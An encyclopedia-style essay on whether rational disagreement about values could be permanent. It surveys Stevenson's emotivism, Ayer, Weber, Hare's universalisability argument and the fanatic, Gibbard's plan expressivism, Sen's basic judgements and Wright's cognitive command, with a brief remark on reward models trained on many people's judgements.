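# Whether rational disagreement about values can be permanent or must converge

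## What is a disagreement about values, and what would make it permanent?

A disagreement about values is a disagreement over what is good, right or worth wanting. Philosophers dispute whether any such disagreement could persist after both sides had taken in every relevant fact and sound argument. In *Facts and Values*, Charles L. Stevenson (1963) gives the example of a union representative who says a company ought to pay its workers more and a company representative who says their pay ought to stay the same. Part of their disagreement is factual. They may differ over how far the cost of living has risen, how badly the workers are faring on their present pay, what the company earns, and whether it could raise wages and still make a profit. Accountants and statisticians could in principle settle these questions. But the union also wants wages to rise and the company wants them to stay where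 they are, and that opposition could remain after the factual questions were settled.

Stevenson called the factual part *disagreement in belief*, in which two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true. He called the other part *disagreement in attitude*, in which two people have aims or preferences that cannot both be satisfied. He used "attitude" to mean any disposition to be for or against something, including love, moral approval, and a mild liking for one restaurant over another.

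Most arguments about values involve disagreements in both belief and attitude, but Stevenson thought that attitudes determine which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. Suppose a union wants higher wages, and the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago. The union can accept this and call it irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change what either side wants. If the company comes to favor higher wages, the union will stop arguing, even if they still disagree about the cost of living. But if they agree on every figure and still want different things, neither will feel that they have settled anything.

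A disagreement *about* attitudes is still a disagreement in belief. For example, two people who differ over whether most voters will favour a tax may both like the tax, and a count of votes will show which of them was right. Stevenson also added a condition to his definitions, that neither party is content to leave the other's view alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* separates the activity of having a disagreement, which needs some such condition, from the state of disagreeing, which two people can be in without ever having heard of each other. The state is what matters for permanence, because people who stop arguing out of tiredness or politeness may still disagree.

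### Beliefs or attitudes?

Philosophers do not agree on what kind of disagreement a moral dispute fundamentally is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) compares the options using the example of Jane, who thinks eating meat is morally wrong, and Eric, who denies it.

*Cognitivism* is the view that value judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Its best-known form is *moral realism*, on which some value judgements are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. For a realist, Jane and Eric's disagreement is like one about whether the Earth is older than four thousand years. She affirms a claim that he denies, so they cannot both be right.

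Cognitivists who are not realists find it harder to explain how Jane and Eric disagree. On simple subjectivism, the crudest such view, Jane is reporting that she disapproves of eating meat and Eric is reporting that he does not. Both reports can be true, so the disagreement seems to disappear, and critics commonly count this against the view. Relativists who hold that each speaker's claim is about his or her own moral standards face the same problem whenever those standards differ. Some of them avoid this problem by adopting the non-cognitivists' account of disagreement.

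*Non-cognitivism* is the view that value judgements are fundamentally attitudes, such as approval, desire or planning, rather than beliefs. Philosophers often distinguish the two by what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* calls direction of fit: a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to match it. On this account, Jane and Eric disagree because she is against people's eating meat and he is not. Her attitude has to concern what other people eat as well as what she eats. If she merely disliked the taste, each could eat what they wanted and they would have no disagreement. Subjectivism also connects moral talk with approval, but it holds that Jane is stating a belief about herself, which is true if she does disapprove, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains,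 whereas non-cognitivism holds that she is expressing the disapproval itself.

Philosophers dispute whether a clash of attitudes counts as a disagreement. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer point out in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement* that if moral judgements are like desires, it is puzzling why people think they disagree about morality at all. Two runners who each want to win the same race have desires that cannot both be satisfied, but nobody would say they disagree about values. So Stevenson's definition is probably too broad as an account of *moral* disagreement. It does correctly identify the conflict that would remain between the union and the company once they shared all their beliefs about wages and profits.

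Realism is only loosely tied to the expectation of agreement, and non-cognitivism to the expectation of permanent disagreement. A realist can think that some people would never recognize the moral truth, and a non-cognitivist can hope that people are similar enough for shared knowledge to bring their attitudes together. Even Stevenson, who argued that reasoning may be unable to settle some disputes, declined to say how likely that was in practice.

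### Ideal conditions, and two senses of "rational"

A disagreement is *permanent*, in the sense that interests philosophers, if it would survive ideal conditions: full factual information, no errors of reasoning, no bias, and unlimited time to reflect and discuss. Philosophers often call such disagreement "radical" or "deep", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a slightly weaker standard, the best conditions human inquirers could hope to achieve. Permanence in this sense doesn't depend on how long people actually argue, so even a dispute they drop after ten minutes can be permanent. Two people may argue about the death penalty all their lives because one believes that it deters murder and the other does not, but their disagreement isn't permanent if the right figures would have resolved it.

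Nobody has been in ideal conditions, so any claim that a dispute is permanent rests on a judgement about what would happen in them. That judgement depends on what counts as a defect in the parties' thinking, which philosophers have not settled. Many treat the influence of emotion on moral judgement as a distortion, while others think emotions help people see what matters. Some count it as a defect not to have worked one's moral views into a coherent system, which most people have not done. The more defects on the list, the fewer disagreements will count as permanent, and including "has the wrong values" would rule out permanent disagreement by definition.

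The word "rational" is similarly ambiguous. In a thin sense, a rational person is coherent and informed. Philosophers call the coherence part structural rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that this requires getting on her bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike. She is being incoherent, whether or not she has good reason to shop. In a thick sense, often called substantive rationality, a rational person also responds correctly to the reasons there are. The philosopher Daniel Fogal gives the example of spending one's life memorising telephone numbers, which a person could do coherently but which is irrational in the thick sense.

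The thin sense of rationality is attractive as a neutral standard because opponents can share it. Ravi, another of the encyclopedia's examples, believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will agree that he cannot sensibly keep both beliefs. They will disagree about which one he should give up, and anyone who takes a side on that joins the argument about tax. Judgements of thick rationality generally require taking a side in this way, because one cannot say that someone has failed to respond to a reason without first holding that it is a reason.

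The same two people can count as rational in the thin sense but not in the thick sense, as a case from Stevenson's 1937 paper *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* shows. Two men argue over whether a public dole (state relief for the unemployed) would be a good thing. One is sympathetic and the other is cold, and they still disagree after learning everything the dole would bring about. In the thin sense, the cold man has made no mistake, so this is a disagreement between two rational people that no further fact will end. In the thick sense, if the suffering of the poor is a reason for everyone to favour relief, the cold man is irrational to the extent that he fails to respond to it, and the case no longer shows that rational people can disagree for ever.

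Part of this disagreement is about the word "rational". Some philosophers who write about action reserve it for coherence, while those who write about knowledge mostly hold that a person who ignores the evidence is irrational, however coherent. Changing the definition cannot settle whether there are reasons that bind the cold man regardless of what he cares about. Ideal conditions, as defined above, stay close to the thin sense of "rational", but "no bias" is ambiguous. It can mean weighing facts without distortion, or it can mean giving other people's interests their proper weight, in which case the cold man does not meet the ideal conditions.

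The thick sense does not guarantee agreement either. Reasons sometimes permit a choice without requiring it, as when a person has good enough reason to go to the supermarket and good enough reason to stay at home. If reasons about how to live are also like this, two people could respond correctly to all of them and still want different things. An argument for agreement that uses the thick sense must therefore also assume that the reasons are the same for everybody and that they permit only one answer.

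### What "must converge" can mean

*Convergence* occurs when people who start with different values come to hold the same ones. The claim that rational people must converge can be a prediction about actual people, a claim about idealised people, or a claim about what value words mean. Evidence for one of these claims may give little support to the others.

The claim that values converge can be read as a prediction about what happens to real populations as they learn, talk and grow richer. The evidence for that prediction is historical and experimental. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity will come to aim at the same good, cites World Values Survey findings that industrialising societies tend to move from traditional towards secular values and from a concern with survival towards self-expression. This trend is real, but it could have come from better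 reasoning, prosperity, the demands of trade, or who happened to industrialise first and win the wars.

If the claim that values must converge is about idealised people, it means that they would come to share values under ideal conditions, whether or not anyone ever reaches those conditions. Current agreement or disagreement doesn't settle whether this is true, since ignorance may be sustaining the disagreement. Forethought doubts the claim, since people who make no factual or conceptual mistakes may still end up with very different values because they start from different ethical views and trust different ways of reflecting.

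Suppose "X is good" just means that most people would approve of X if they knew its nature and consequences. Then any two people who understand the word and know how informed opinion would fall must agree on whether X is good. Stevenson rejected this definition as "democratic propaganda in the guise of a definition". Someone with aristocratic leanings could reply, without misusing the word, that the majority's approval has nothing to do with goodness, however well informed it is. Even if he accepted the definition and agreed that X is "good", he might go on opposing X. He and his opponents would then agree in belief and disagree in attitude, as the union and the company did once they had agreed on the figures.

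Compromise is one of several things that look like convergence from outside. A union and a company might send a wage dispute to arbitration because each prefers even an unwelcome ruling to continued deadlock. They now agree on a procedure, but each still wants the wage it wanted before, so either may reopen the dispute when its bargaining position improves.

*Conformity* is harder to tell apart from convergence through reasoning, because people who conform can come to hold the new value sincerely. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under intense pressure from the US federal government, announced a revelation that the church should give up polygamy, then one of its defining practices. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity. By the bare definition this is convergence with the rest of American society, but it began with coercion rather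 than with a new fact or a corrected error. Stevenson described a gentler version, in which one person calls a thing good, a listener warms to it and repeats the judgement, and a community gradually comes to share the attitude. So finding that people's values have moved closer together doesn't show whether reasoning moved them.

People can also *agree on an action for different reasons*. Someone who thinks a person's good consists only of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both favour curing diseases, because health helps with both. Forethought argues that such agreement tends to break down as people gain the power to pursue their ends more exactly. The first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left in it, which the second might consider a poor sort of life. A practical test is to vary the circumstances and see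 whether people change course together, which they are more likely to do if they share a value than if they share only a policy.

These distinctions matter for AI because developers train many systems on the judgements of large numbers of people, often by fitting a single scoring function, called a reward model, to those judgements. If those people would converge under ideal conditions, one objective could in principle represent what they would all come to want. Otherwise, it has to be a compromise or favour some people's values over others'.

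## Why do non-cognitivists hold that rational people may never agree?

In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917, the sociologist Max Weber argued that no science could tell people how to live. Doctors assume that they should preserve life and reduce suffering, but nothing in medicine establishes whether a dying patient who begs to die should be allowed to. Legal scholars can work out which rule serves a given purpose, but their methods can't show that there ought to be law at all. Weber thought scientific progress would not change this, because "the ultimately possible attitudes toward life are irreconcilable". In the Sermon on the Mount, for example, Jesus tells his followers not to resist evil, whereas a worldly code of dignity requires people to resist it or share the blame when it wins. Weber thought nobody could refute either ethic scientifically, and that each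 person had to decide which was good and which was evil.

Weber thought scientists could still show which means an end requires and what side effects those means will have. Someone who finds the means intolerable must then choose between accepting them and giving up the end. Scientists can also show which ultimate positions a practical stand is consistent with. Weber thought a teacher's first task was to make students face "inconvenient" facts, meaning facts awkward for their own party. Any of this might change a person's mind about a policy, but it can't establish which ultimate end they should adopt.

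Weber mostly asserted, rather than argued, that ultimate values are irreconcilable. Many of his examples show only that values conflict, as when a poem is beautiful in the very respect in which it isn't good. Two people could both recognize this conflict and still agree on how much of one value to give up for the other. To conclude that disagreement may be permanent, Weber also needs the claim that no rational method governs that choice. That claim follows from the limits of science only if science and logic are the only rational methods.

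A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that a sentence which isn't true by definition makes a statement only if observation could count for or against it. "Stealing money is wrong" fails this test, so Ayer concluded that it states nothing and only expresses disapproval, as if one had written "Stealing money!!" with thick exclamation marks. G. E. Moore had objected that simple subjectivism leaves people nothing to dispute, although they plainly do argue about values. Ayer admitted that this objection also applied to his own theory, and replied that people never really argue about values.

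According to Ayer, people who seem to be arguing about values are arguing about facts. We tell an opponent that he has misread someone's motive, misjudged the effects of an action or overlooked special circumstances. This usually works because most of the people we argue with had the same moral education as we did. If someone with a different upbringing accepts all the facts and still disagrees, we give up arguing and call his moral sense distorted or undeveloped, which Ayer regarded as mere abuse. Ayer did allow arguments from consistency. If someone condemns every action of a certain type, we can show him that a particular action is of that type and that he must therefore condemn it, but we can't argue him into the principle itself.

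Ayer challenged doubters to construct even an imaginary moral argument that doesn't reduce to a question of logic or fact. One attempt starts with a woman who believes that lying is always wrong. A friend asks whether she would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, and she gives up the principle. She has learned no new fact, and from logic she can conclude only that she can't keep both the principle and her verdict on the case. Ayer could reply that one feeling gave way to another. He may be right, but he would still be conceding that people can change their principles by thinking about them, and his reply wouldn't settle how much their principles could change this way.

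Ayer never abandoned his theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*. But non-cognitivists don't need his test of meaning. Oya (2019) points out in *Classical Emotivism* that one can accept emotivism (the view that moral judgements express emotions or attitudes) on other grounds, as Stevenson did.

### Stevenson's argument

Stevenson agreed with Ayer that argument may fail to bring people to agree about values, but he thought they really do dispute about them, because they can disagree in attitude as well as in belief. He developed his argument in his 1937 paper, in *Ethics and Language* (1944), and in a 1948 essay.

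1. A dispute about values is mainly a clash of attitudes. It ends when the attitudes agree, even if some factual questions are still open.
2. A reason, in such a dispute, is a statement of fact that a speaker expects to alter somebody's attitude.
3. A statement of fact alters an attitude by changing what someone believes. If the attitude doesn't depend on the belief, it will stay as it was.
4. So reasons can settle a dispute only to the extent that the clash of attitudes rests on a clash of beliefs.
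5. A clash of attitudes might rest on something else, such as temperament, early training or social position.
6. So two people could share all their beliefs, make no error of logic or evidence, and still disagree about what is good.

In the 1937 paper, Stevenson illustrated the first four steps with two people planning an evening out. One wants to go to the cinema and the other to a symphony. The first mentions that Greta Garbo is in the film, and the second replies that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Either fact might change what the other person wants, which would end the disagreement. Stevenson thought facts supported moral judgements in the same way that the reason supports the command in "Close the door, or we'll catch cold". The prospect of a cold gives the listener a motive to obey, but it doesn't make the command true or probable.

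Facts can change attitudes in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who disapproves of policies that burden the poor and make little difference to the rich. If Smith has called a policy good because he thinks it isn't one of these, he must change his verdict or contradict himself once he learns that it is. If he has never thought about the policy, the same information may turn him against it. Stevenson also noted that people sometimes drop an attitude when they learn where it came from.

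Permanent disagreement enters at the fifth step. Oya quotes Stevenson's example of John, who wants to play football although his mother doesn't want him to, even though they agree about the dangers. In a second version of his argument about state relief for the unemployed, Stevenson replaced the sympathetic man and the cold man with one who is poor and out of work and another who is rich. This version is less convincing as a case of permanent disagreement. If each man is only favouring his own financial interests, "no bias" in the definition of ideal conditions might rule out both attitudes. The difference between sympathy and coldness is harder to dismiss, because the cold man need not be favouring himself.

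For Stevenson, learning a fact can end a dispute without resolving the difference in values behind it. Suppose one man supports poor relief out of sympathy, and another, who cares little about the poor, opposes it. If the second man learns that relief prevents riots, he may come to support it because he dislikes disorder. The two men then favour the same policy and stop arguing, but the second cares no more about the poor than he did before.

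The conclusion is conditional. Reason cannot settle a clash of attitudes that doesn't rest on belief, but in the 1948 essay Stevenson said that we usually don't know at the start of an argument whether it does. He used the term "heuristic maxim" for the assumption that agreement on the facts will always bring agreement in attitude. The assumption is useful because it makes people look for hidden factual differences and keep talking, but he thought nothing then known made it probable. He had been a little bolder in 1937, when he wrote that there was little reason to believe all disagreement is rooted in belief. Neither paper identifies an actual dispute that reason cannot settle.

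Stevenson thought that people who have run out of reasons can still turn to persuasion. The sympathetic man may describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold man comes to feel for them. Stevenson called this method non-rational, but he didn't look down on it, since he thought that our personalities grow through this kind of contact with others. It's questionable, though, whether the method is always non-rational. If the cold man knew that the unemployed were hungry but had never grasped what hunger was like, the description may have taught him something. If full information includes that kind of knowledge, far fewer disagreements could survive it.

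### Are Stevenson's reasons only causes?

Stevenson defined a reason by the effect a speaker expects it to have. Critics objected that what moves people is often irrelevant. His colleague Richard Brandt imagined a man who turns against socialised medicine because his favourite club would expel him for supporting it. The thought of expulsion alters his attitude, so by Stevenson's definition it seems as good a reason as any other. Most people would say it has no bearing on whether socialised medicine is good.

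Stevenson replied in 1950 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that calling a reason irrelevant often means saying that it *ought not* to influence someone's judgement. That is itself a value judgement, and he was willing to make it. But he meant his theory to describe how people argue, without saying which arguments they should accept.

The reply deals with Brandt's example, but it changes what one can conclude from the theory. Suppose the sympathetic man says that the suffering of the poor ought to count with everyone, and the cold man denies it. On Stevenson's account, they now have a second disagreement in attitude, about what should influence their attitudes to relief. No neutral standard of relevance can settle it. Stevenson's argument therefore shows that two people who are rational in the thin sense might never agree. It leaves open whether the cold man is rational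 in the thick sense, because the theory includes no account of what reasons there are. A cognitivist who thinks that suffering is a reason for everybody can accept most of what Stevenson said about the psychology of argument but reject his restriction of reason to facts and logic.

A related worry is that Stevenson makes moral attitudes too much like tastes. H. J. McCloskey objected that someone who moves from Germany to England can cultivate a liking for English beer, but nobody can cultivate a new moral belief that way. Allan (2015), in *A Defence of Emotivism*, replies that moral attitudes are a person's most lasting and reflective ones, including ideals about what sort of person to be. We don't choose these attitudes, just as we don't choose to believe that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. People can also use them to judge their other attitudes. McCloskey imagined a man who discovers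 on reflection that he has always looked down on other races, and Allan argues that emotivism allows the man to decide to suppress that attitude.

If Allan is right, reflection can do more than the six steps suggest, because it can reveal conflicts among one person's attitudes as well as between two people's beliefs. Some disagreements will end when a man finds that his contempt doesn't fit his own ideal of fairness. But someone without such a conflict would have nothing to correct.

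### Would permanent disagreement bring moral chaos?

The philosopher Brand Blanshard warned in 1949 that it would be "an international disaster" if people generally accepted emotivism. His fear is easy to understand so soon after the war. If reason may be unable to settle a dispute with a fascist, only force and propaganda seem to be left. Yale had denied Stevenson tenure a few years earlier, apparently because *Ethics and Language* allowed that reason might be unable to settle some ethical disputes.

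One reply is that a theory can have terrible effects and still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reply and then Stevenson's own, which was that belief in an objective moral truth would offer little protection, since the existence of such a truth doesn't make dictators give way. He thought that people who care about altruism have to fight for it with moral language and clear reasons, and that they serve it badly if they rely on "fancied realms".

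Stevenson's answer is persuasive about dictators. It is less persuasive about disputes between people of good will, who might put more effort into an argument if they thought there was an answer to find. But his theory doesn't imply that they should stop arguing, since they can't know in advance that their disagreement is hopeless. In later work he argued that an emotivist can sincerely say "I approve of many things that may not be right". Someone who says this expects that some considerations they haven't yet encountered ought to change their attitude, and is ready to hear them.

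Permanent disagreement doesn't commit anyone to treating both sides as equally right. On Stevenson's mature view, as Oya explains, to call a moral judgement true is to repeat it and so to express the same attitude. The sympathetic man can therefore still say that the cold man's view is false after all the facts are known, though he can't expect that the cold man will have to agree.

### Hare and the fanatic

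The New World Encyclopedia describes *The Language of Morals* (1952), by the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, as a defence of rational moral argument against the "propaganda" that Hare believed Stevenson was encouraging. Hare was himself a non-cognitivist. He held that a moral judgement is a prescription, something like a command, which a person sincerely accepts only if they are prepared to act on it. But he also held that prescriptions have a logic, which people can use to argue about values.

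The central rule of this logic is *universalisability*. If I say that I ought to do something to you, I must also say that anyone ought to do it to anyone else in the same kind of situation, including to me if I were in your place. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare gave the example of a man who wants to imprison his debtor and also owes money to someone else. If he says that creditors ought to imprison their debtors, he is prescribing that his own creditor imprison him. He doesn't want that, so he must withdraw the judgement. The argument would still apply if he had no debts, because he would have to consider the case in which he did.

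Besides logic, the argument requires the man to know the facts, imagine being in the debtor's position, and want to stay out of prison. As long as only interests are at stake, most people do want what the argument requires. In the chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) considers people who trample on the interests of others in pursuit of an ideal. His main example is a fascist. A committed Nazi who is asked whether he would want to die if he turned out to be Jewish may say yes. He has then prescribed universally, with full knowledge, and has passed the test. Hare called such a person a *fanatic*.

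In 1963 Hare accepted that argument could do nothing more with a fanatic who consistently accepts the consequences of his view, even for himself. He thought such fanatics were rare, and that most Nazis, faced with convincing proof that they and their families were Jewish, would find that they couldn't accept the consequences. This is a prediction about psychology, and if it is correct, moral argument can settle many more disagreements than Stevenson's examples suggest. But permanent disagreement remains possible, because the liberal and the fanatic can agree on all the facts and both be consistent, while one forbids what the other demands.

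### Hare's later case for agreement

By the time he wrote *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare believed he could deal with the fanatic too. He argued that full information about a policy includes what it would be like for each person affected, with that person's own desires. He claimed that I can't fully know how badly you want your suffering to stop unless I now have an equally strong preference that it stop in the hypothetical case where I am in your position and have your desires.

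A moral prescription must be universalisable, meaning that I can accept it whichever position I occupy. I must therefore weigh the preferences of everyone affected together, as I would weigh conflicting desires of my own. Suppose a fanatic wants to expel a family of four from his town, and we could measure the strength of his desire as 6 and each family member's desire to stay as 5. When he has taken on all their preferences, he finds 20 against expulsion and only 6 for it, so he can't prescribe it. Anyone else who knows the same facts will get the same totals and agree. Hare concluded that informed and logical moral thinkers would be utilitarians, who try to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible overall.

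A fanatic could still win if his desire were stronger than the family's desires combined. Hare accepted this, but he thought that no real person had such a desire. If someone did, Hare thought, everyone who reasoned correctly would have to side with him. This conclusion is odd, but it preserves agreement. Hare therefore held both that moral judgements are prescriptions and that rational people who make them would converge.

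The argument depends heavily on the claim that understanding a desire produces a matching one. This claim is plausible for pain. If I grasp how much a burn hurts you, it is hard to see how I could be indifferent to being burned if I were in your place. The claim is much less plausible for other desires. A recovering alcoholic may know exactly how strongly he would want a drink if he relapsed, and still want his friends to refuse him one in that case. A fanatic could likewise understand the desires he would have as a victim and reject them.

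Hare also has to treat the fanatic's ideal as one more preference, which counts according to its strength. The fanatic thinks instead that the ideal should prevail however few people share it and however weakly they feel about it. Hare would answer that the fanatic is giving his own preference extra weight because it is his, which universalisability forbids. But the fanatic can prescribe that everyone follow the ideal, himself included, even in a world where he had never come to care about it. This prescription gives him no special weight. To rule it out, Hare needs the rule that only preferences count and that they count by strength, which looks like a moral principle rather than a rule of logic.

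Even if Hare's argument works, a person can avoid it by making no moral judgements. Hare called this person the *amoralist* and admitted that he need not be inconsistent. Hare could offer him only practical advice, chiefly that people who cultivate ordinary moral dispositions tend to have better lives. The cold man could therefore refuse to say that anybody ought to do anything about the unemployed, and still vote against relief. He would have no moral belief or prescription for Hare to correct, but he and the sympathetic man would still disagree in attitude. So Hare's conclusion is that people must agree if they understand one another in a particular way and are willing to make moral judgements, which does not show that all rational people must converge.

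### Gibbard on disagreement as a clash of plans

Stevenson's definition of disagreement in attitude had a different weakness, since it also covers the two runners who want to win the same race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Allan Gibbard among the philosophers who tried to improve on Stevenson's idea. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard proposed that to judge that something is the thing to do is to plan to do it. People can plan for situations they will never be in, including being someone else, with that person's character and desires.

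On this account, two people disagree when they plan differently for the same situation. The runners don't disagree, because each plans to try to win whichever runner he is. The sympathetic man and the cold man disagree because one plans to support relief if he is in the cold man's situation and the other plans to oppose it. Whether the representatives in the wage dispute disagree depends on whether each thinks the other is right to push for her own side.

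Gibbard counts a difference in plans as a disagreement even when neither party will ever be in the situation, which may seem strange. He argues that a person can't carry out a plan over time without treating yesterday's decision as something to accept or reject now. Someone who rejects it disagrees with their earlier self, although they may never face yesterday's choice again. People who think through their problems together treat one another's plans in the same way, which is why it is useful to treat differences in plan as disagreements. A critic can still ask whether people who have no interest in thinking together are disagreeing or just differing.

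On Gibbard's account, consistency requires that a person not plan both to do and not to do the same thing in the same situation, and that he carry out the steps his plan requires. But two people could know all the facts and plan for every possible situation without contradicting themselves, and the logic of planning would still not require their plans to match. One might plan to relieve suffering wherever he finds it, while the other, a coherent Caligula, plans to cause it for amusement. Each will think the other is making a terrible mistake, which on Gibbard's view means planning to act differently if he were in the other's situation.

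Hare's attempt to derive agreement from logic needs an extra premise, such as the claim that understanding someone's desires gives one a plan to satisfy them. In Gibbard's framework, a person can reject that claim without contradicting himself. But Gibbard, like Stevenson, shows only that consistent and informed people *could* disagree forever, not how often they would.

### Can anyone show that argument has run out?

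The economist Amartya Sen took up that gap in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgements* (1967). Other economists, notably Lionel Robbins, had argued that science can help people who disagree about means, but that those who disagree about ends can only fight or leave each other alone. Sen thought they were too quick to decide which disagreements were about ends. He called a value judgement *basic* for a person if they would keep it whatever the facts turned out to be, and *non-basic* if some conceivable change in the facts would lead them to revise it. If an economist says that a rise in national income makes a country better off, but would take it back on learning that the poor had become poorer, her judgement is non-basic.

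One such case is enough to show that a judgement is non-basic. To show that it is basic, someone would have to check that the person would keep the judgement under every conceivable state of the facts, which nobody can do. Even a person who sincerely says that no fact could change her mind hasn't considered all the facts.

Suppose Nadia thinks it is wrong to pay people for their kidneys and Tom thinks it should be legal. Nadia says that the poor would carry the risk and the rich would get the kidneys. Tom asks whether she would still object if a public fund bought all the kidneys, gave them out by medical need, and accepted only sellers with above-average incomes. Nadia says she would not. Her judgement was non-basic and rested on another, that the poor should not take medical risks for the benefit of the rich.

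They can now investigate whether enough well-off people would sell. Suppose they find that hardly any would, and both accept this. Nadia still opposes payment, and Tom still supports it because patients are dying on the waiting list. She would have changed her judgement if enough well-off people had been willing to sell. People can therefore still disagree when they know all the actual facts, even if their judgements are non-basic, because Sen's distinction concerns every conceivable state of the world, while ideal conditions give people full information only about the actual one.

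Tom can still question the judgement underneath. He asks about a trial that pays poor volunteers to test a drug, which goes to rich patients first and later saves many of the poor. Nadia thinks this might be acceptable, so that judgement is non-basic too. She narrows it to say that the poor should not take medical risks from which people like them will never benefit. Tom applies Hare's test by asking whether she would stand by this if she were the one dying for lack of a kidney. She says she would. That meets the standard of *Freedom and Reason*, but *Moral Thinking* also requires her to give full weight to how much she would want to live, and Tom may suspect that she hasn't really imagined it. Nadia may reply that she has, and that she would be wrong to act on that desire.

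Tom and Nadia might conclude that they have reached a basic difference in values. They might be right, but their only evidence is that Nadia held firm in the last case, after giving way in the first two. Tom could still find a case that changes her mind, or one of her questions could change his. Sen's point is a reason not to treat the argument as finished. But another case might not bring them to agree, because a judgement can be basic even though nobody can prove that it is.

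## Why do cognitivists expect discussion to end in agreement?

If cognitivism is true, Nadia and Tom hold contradictory beliefs about whether it is wrong to pay people for their kidneys, and at least one of those beliefs is false. Cognitivists can use this to construct a short argument for convergence:

1. If two people contradict each other, at least one of them is mistaken.
2. Under ideal conditions, nobody is mistaken.
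3. So under ideal conditions, no two people would contradict each other.

But "mistaken" changes its meaning between the first two steps. In step 1 it means having a false belief, while in step 2 it means having arrived at a belief through ignorance, bad reasoning or bias, which are the only faults that ideal conditions remove. A detective who reasons perfectly from misleading evidence has a false belief but has committed no such fault. Full information would correct the detective's belief because it would include who did it. If full information also includes the moral answer, it would correct whichever of Nadia and Tom is wrong, but the argument becomes trivial because we have simply told them who is right. If it doesn't, cognitivists have to add the premise that anyone who knows all the other facts and reasons without fault will find the moral truth.

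### Cognitive command

The philosopher Crispin Wright stated this premise precisely in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). An area of thought has *cognitive command* if we can know, without examining particular disputes, that every disagreement in it involves a cognitive shortcoming on at least one side. Such shortcomings include missing relevant information, making logical errors, and overlooking evidence or weighing it with bias. Wright exempted disagreements that come from vagueness or from differences in how much evidence people demand, as Davis notes in *An Alternative to Relativism*. If ethics has cognitive command, permanent disagreement is impossible apart from these exceptions. People still might not find the truth, since they can also stop disagreeing by all suspending judgement.

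In *Truth in Ethics*, Wright (1995) compared forming a moral belief, as realists understand it, to taking a photograph. If two photographs of the same scene are incompatible, one of the cameras must have been faulty or misused. If moral beliefs likewise record facts that exist independently of us, something must have gone wrong with Nadia or Tom. Wright thought that realists had to show such a fault in every moral disagreement, and he doubted that they could. He saw no reason to think that one side must always be ignorant or irrational when people disagree about mercy-killing, the moral status of animals or the value of individual freedom.

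Perhaps cognitive command follows from truth alone. In *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, Wright (1994) reports Timothy Williamson's charge that the requirement can be trivialised. One way to trivialise it would be to count every false belief as a cognitive shortcoming, which would rule out permanent disagreement by definition.

Wright examined a more careful version in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb* (2006). Suppose Williamson finds stewed rhubarb delicious and Wright doesn't. Most people would call this a *faultless disagreement*. Wright describes this in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement* (2021) as a disagreement in which neither side has made a mistake or fallen short in how they reached their view. But if rhubarb is delicious, Wright is mistaken. If nobody is mistaken, then, rhubarb isn't delicious, but then Williamson is mistaken. So it can't be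 true that they contradict each other and neither is mistaken.

So far this shows only that at least one of the two people has a false belief. To show a cognitive shortcoming, we also have to assume that truths about taste are always knowable, so that whoever is wrong has failed to know something they could have known. That assumption is plausible, because hardly anyone believes that a food could be delicious in a way no human could ever detect. Wright thought many people would also say that moral truths are always knowable.

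Even then, Wright found a gap in the argument. We can infer "one of them is mistaken" from "it is not the case that neither is mistaken" only if we assume that "rhubarb is delicious" is either true or false. Intuitionist mathematicians refuse to assume this about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. They hold that a mathematical truth must be provable, and nobody can guarantee that the conjecture can be either proved or disproved. Wright argued that we similarly have no guarantee that one side is right in every dispute about taste.

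A cognitivist who wants to argue from truth to convergence therefore has a problem whether or not moral truths must be knowable. If they can be unknowable, people with no cognitive shortcomings might miss them. If they must be knowable, the cognitivist needs a reason to think that every moral dispute has an answer, and the fact that Nadia and Tom contradict each other doesn't give them that reason.

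### Can error and self-interest explain moral disagreement?

Cognitivists can also start from actual disagreements. If most of these come from ordinary shortcomings, cognitivists have some reason to expect agreement once the shortcomings are gone. Richard Boyd, David Brink and Derek Parfit all took this approach in the 1980s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their explanations.

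Boyd pointed to disagreement about non-moral facts. Two cultures may agree that people should do what is best for the dead, yet treat their dead very differently because they disagree about what happens after death. Brink also emphasised how few people have reflected systematically on their moral views. Parfit added in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that secular moral reasoning is young. Religion had constrained moral inquiry, much as it constrained the study of nature before the scientific revolution, so he thought it reasonable to hope that ethics would come to resemble the sciences.

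The most developed of these explanations concerns self-interest. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, gives the example of the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger, who argue that people in rich countries should give away almost all their money to relieve famine. Even if they are right, it is easy to explain why hardly anyone agrees, because people who agreed would have to either give up most of their belongings or admit to being terrible people.

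Enoch also thinks self-interest explains why people disagree more about ethics than about mathematics, where the answers rarely affect their interests. When people have a stake in a scientific question, as some religious groups have in evolution and social classes have in economics, they disagree about it more. Moral opinions also tend to follow interests, so it would be surprising if the American South had opposed slavery while the North defended it, or if the rich were mostly socialists and the poor mostly libertarians.

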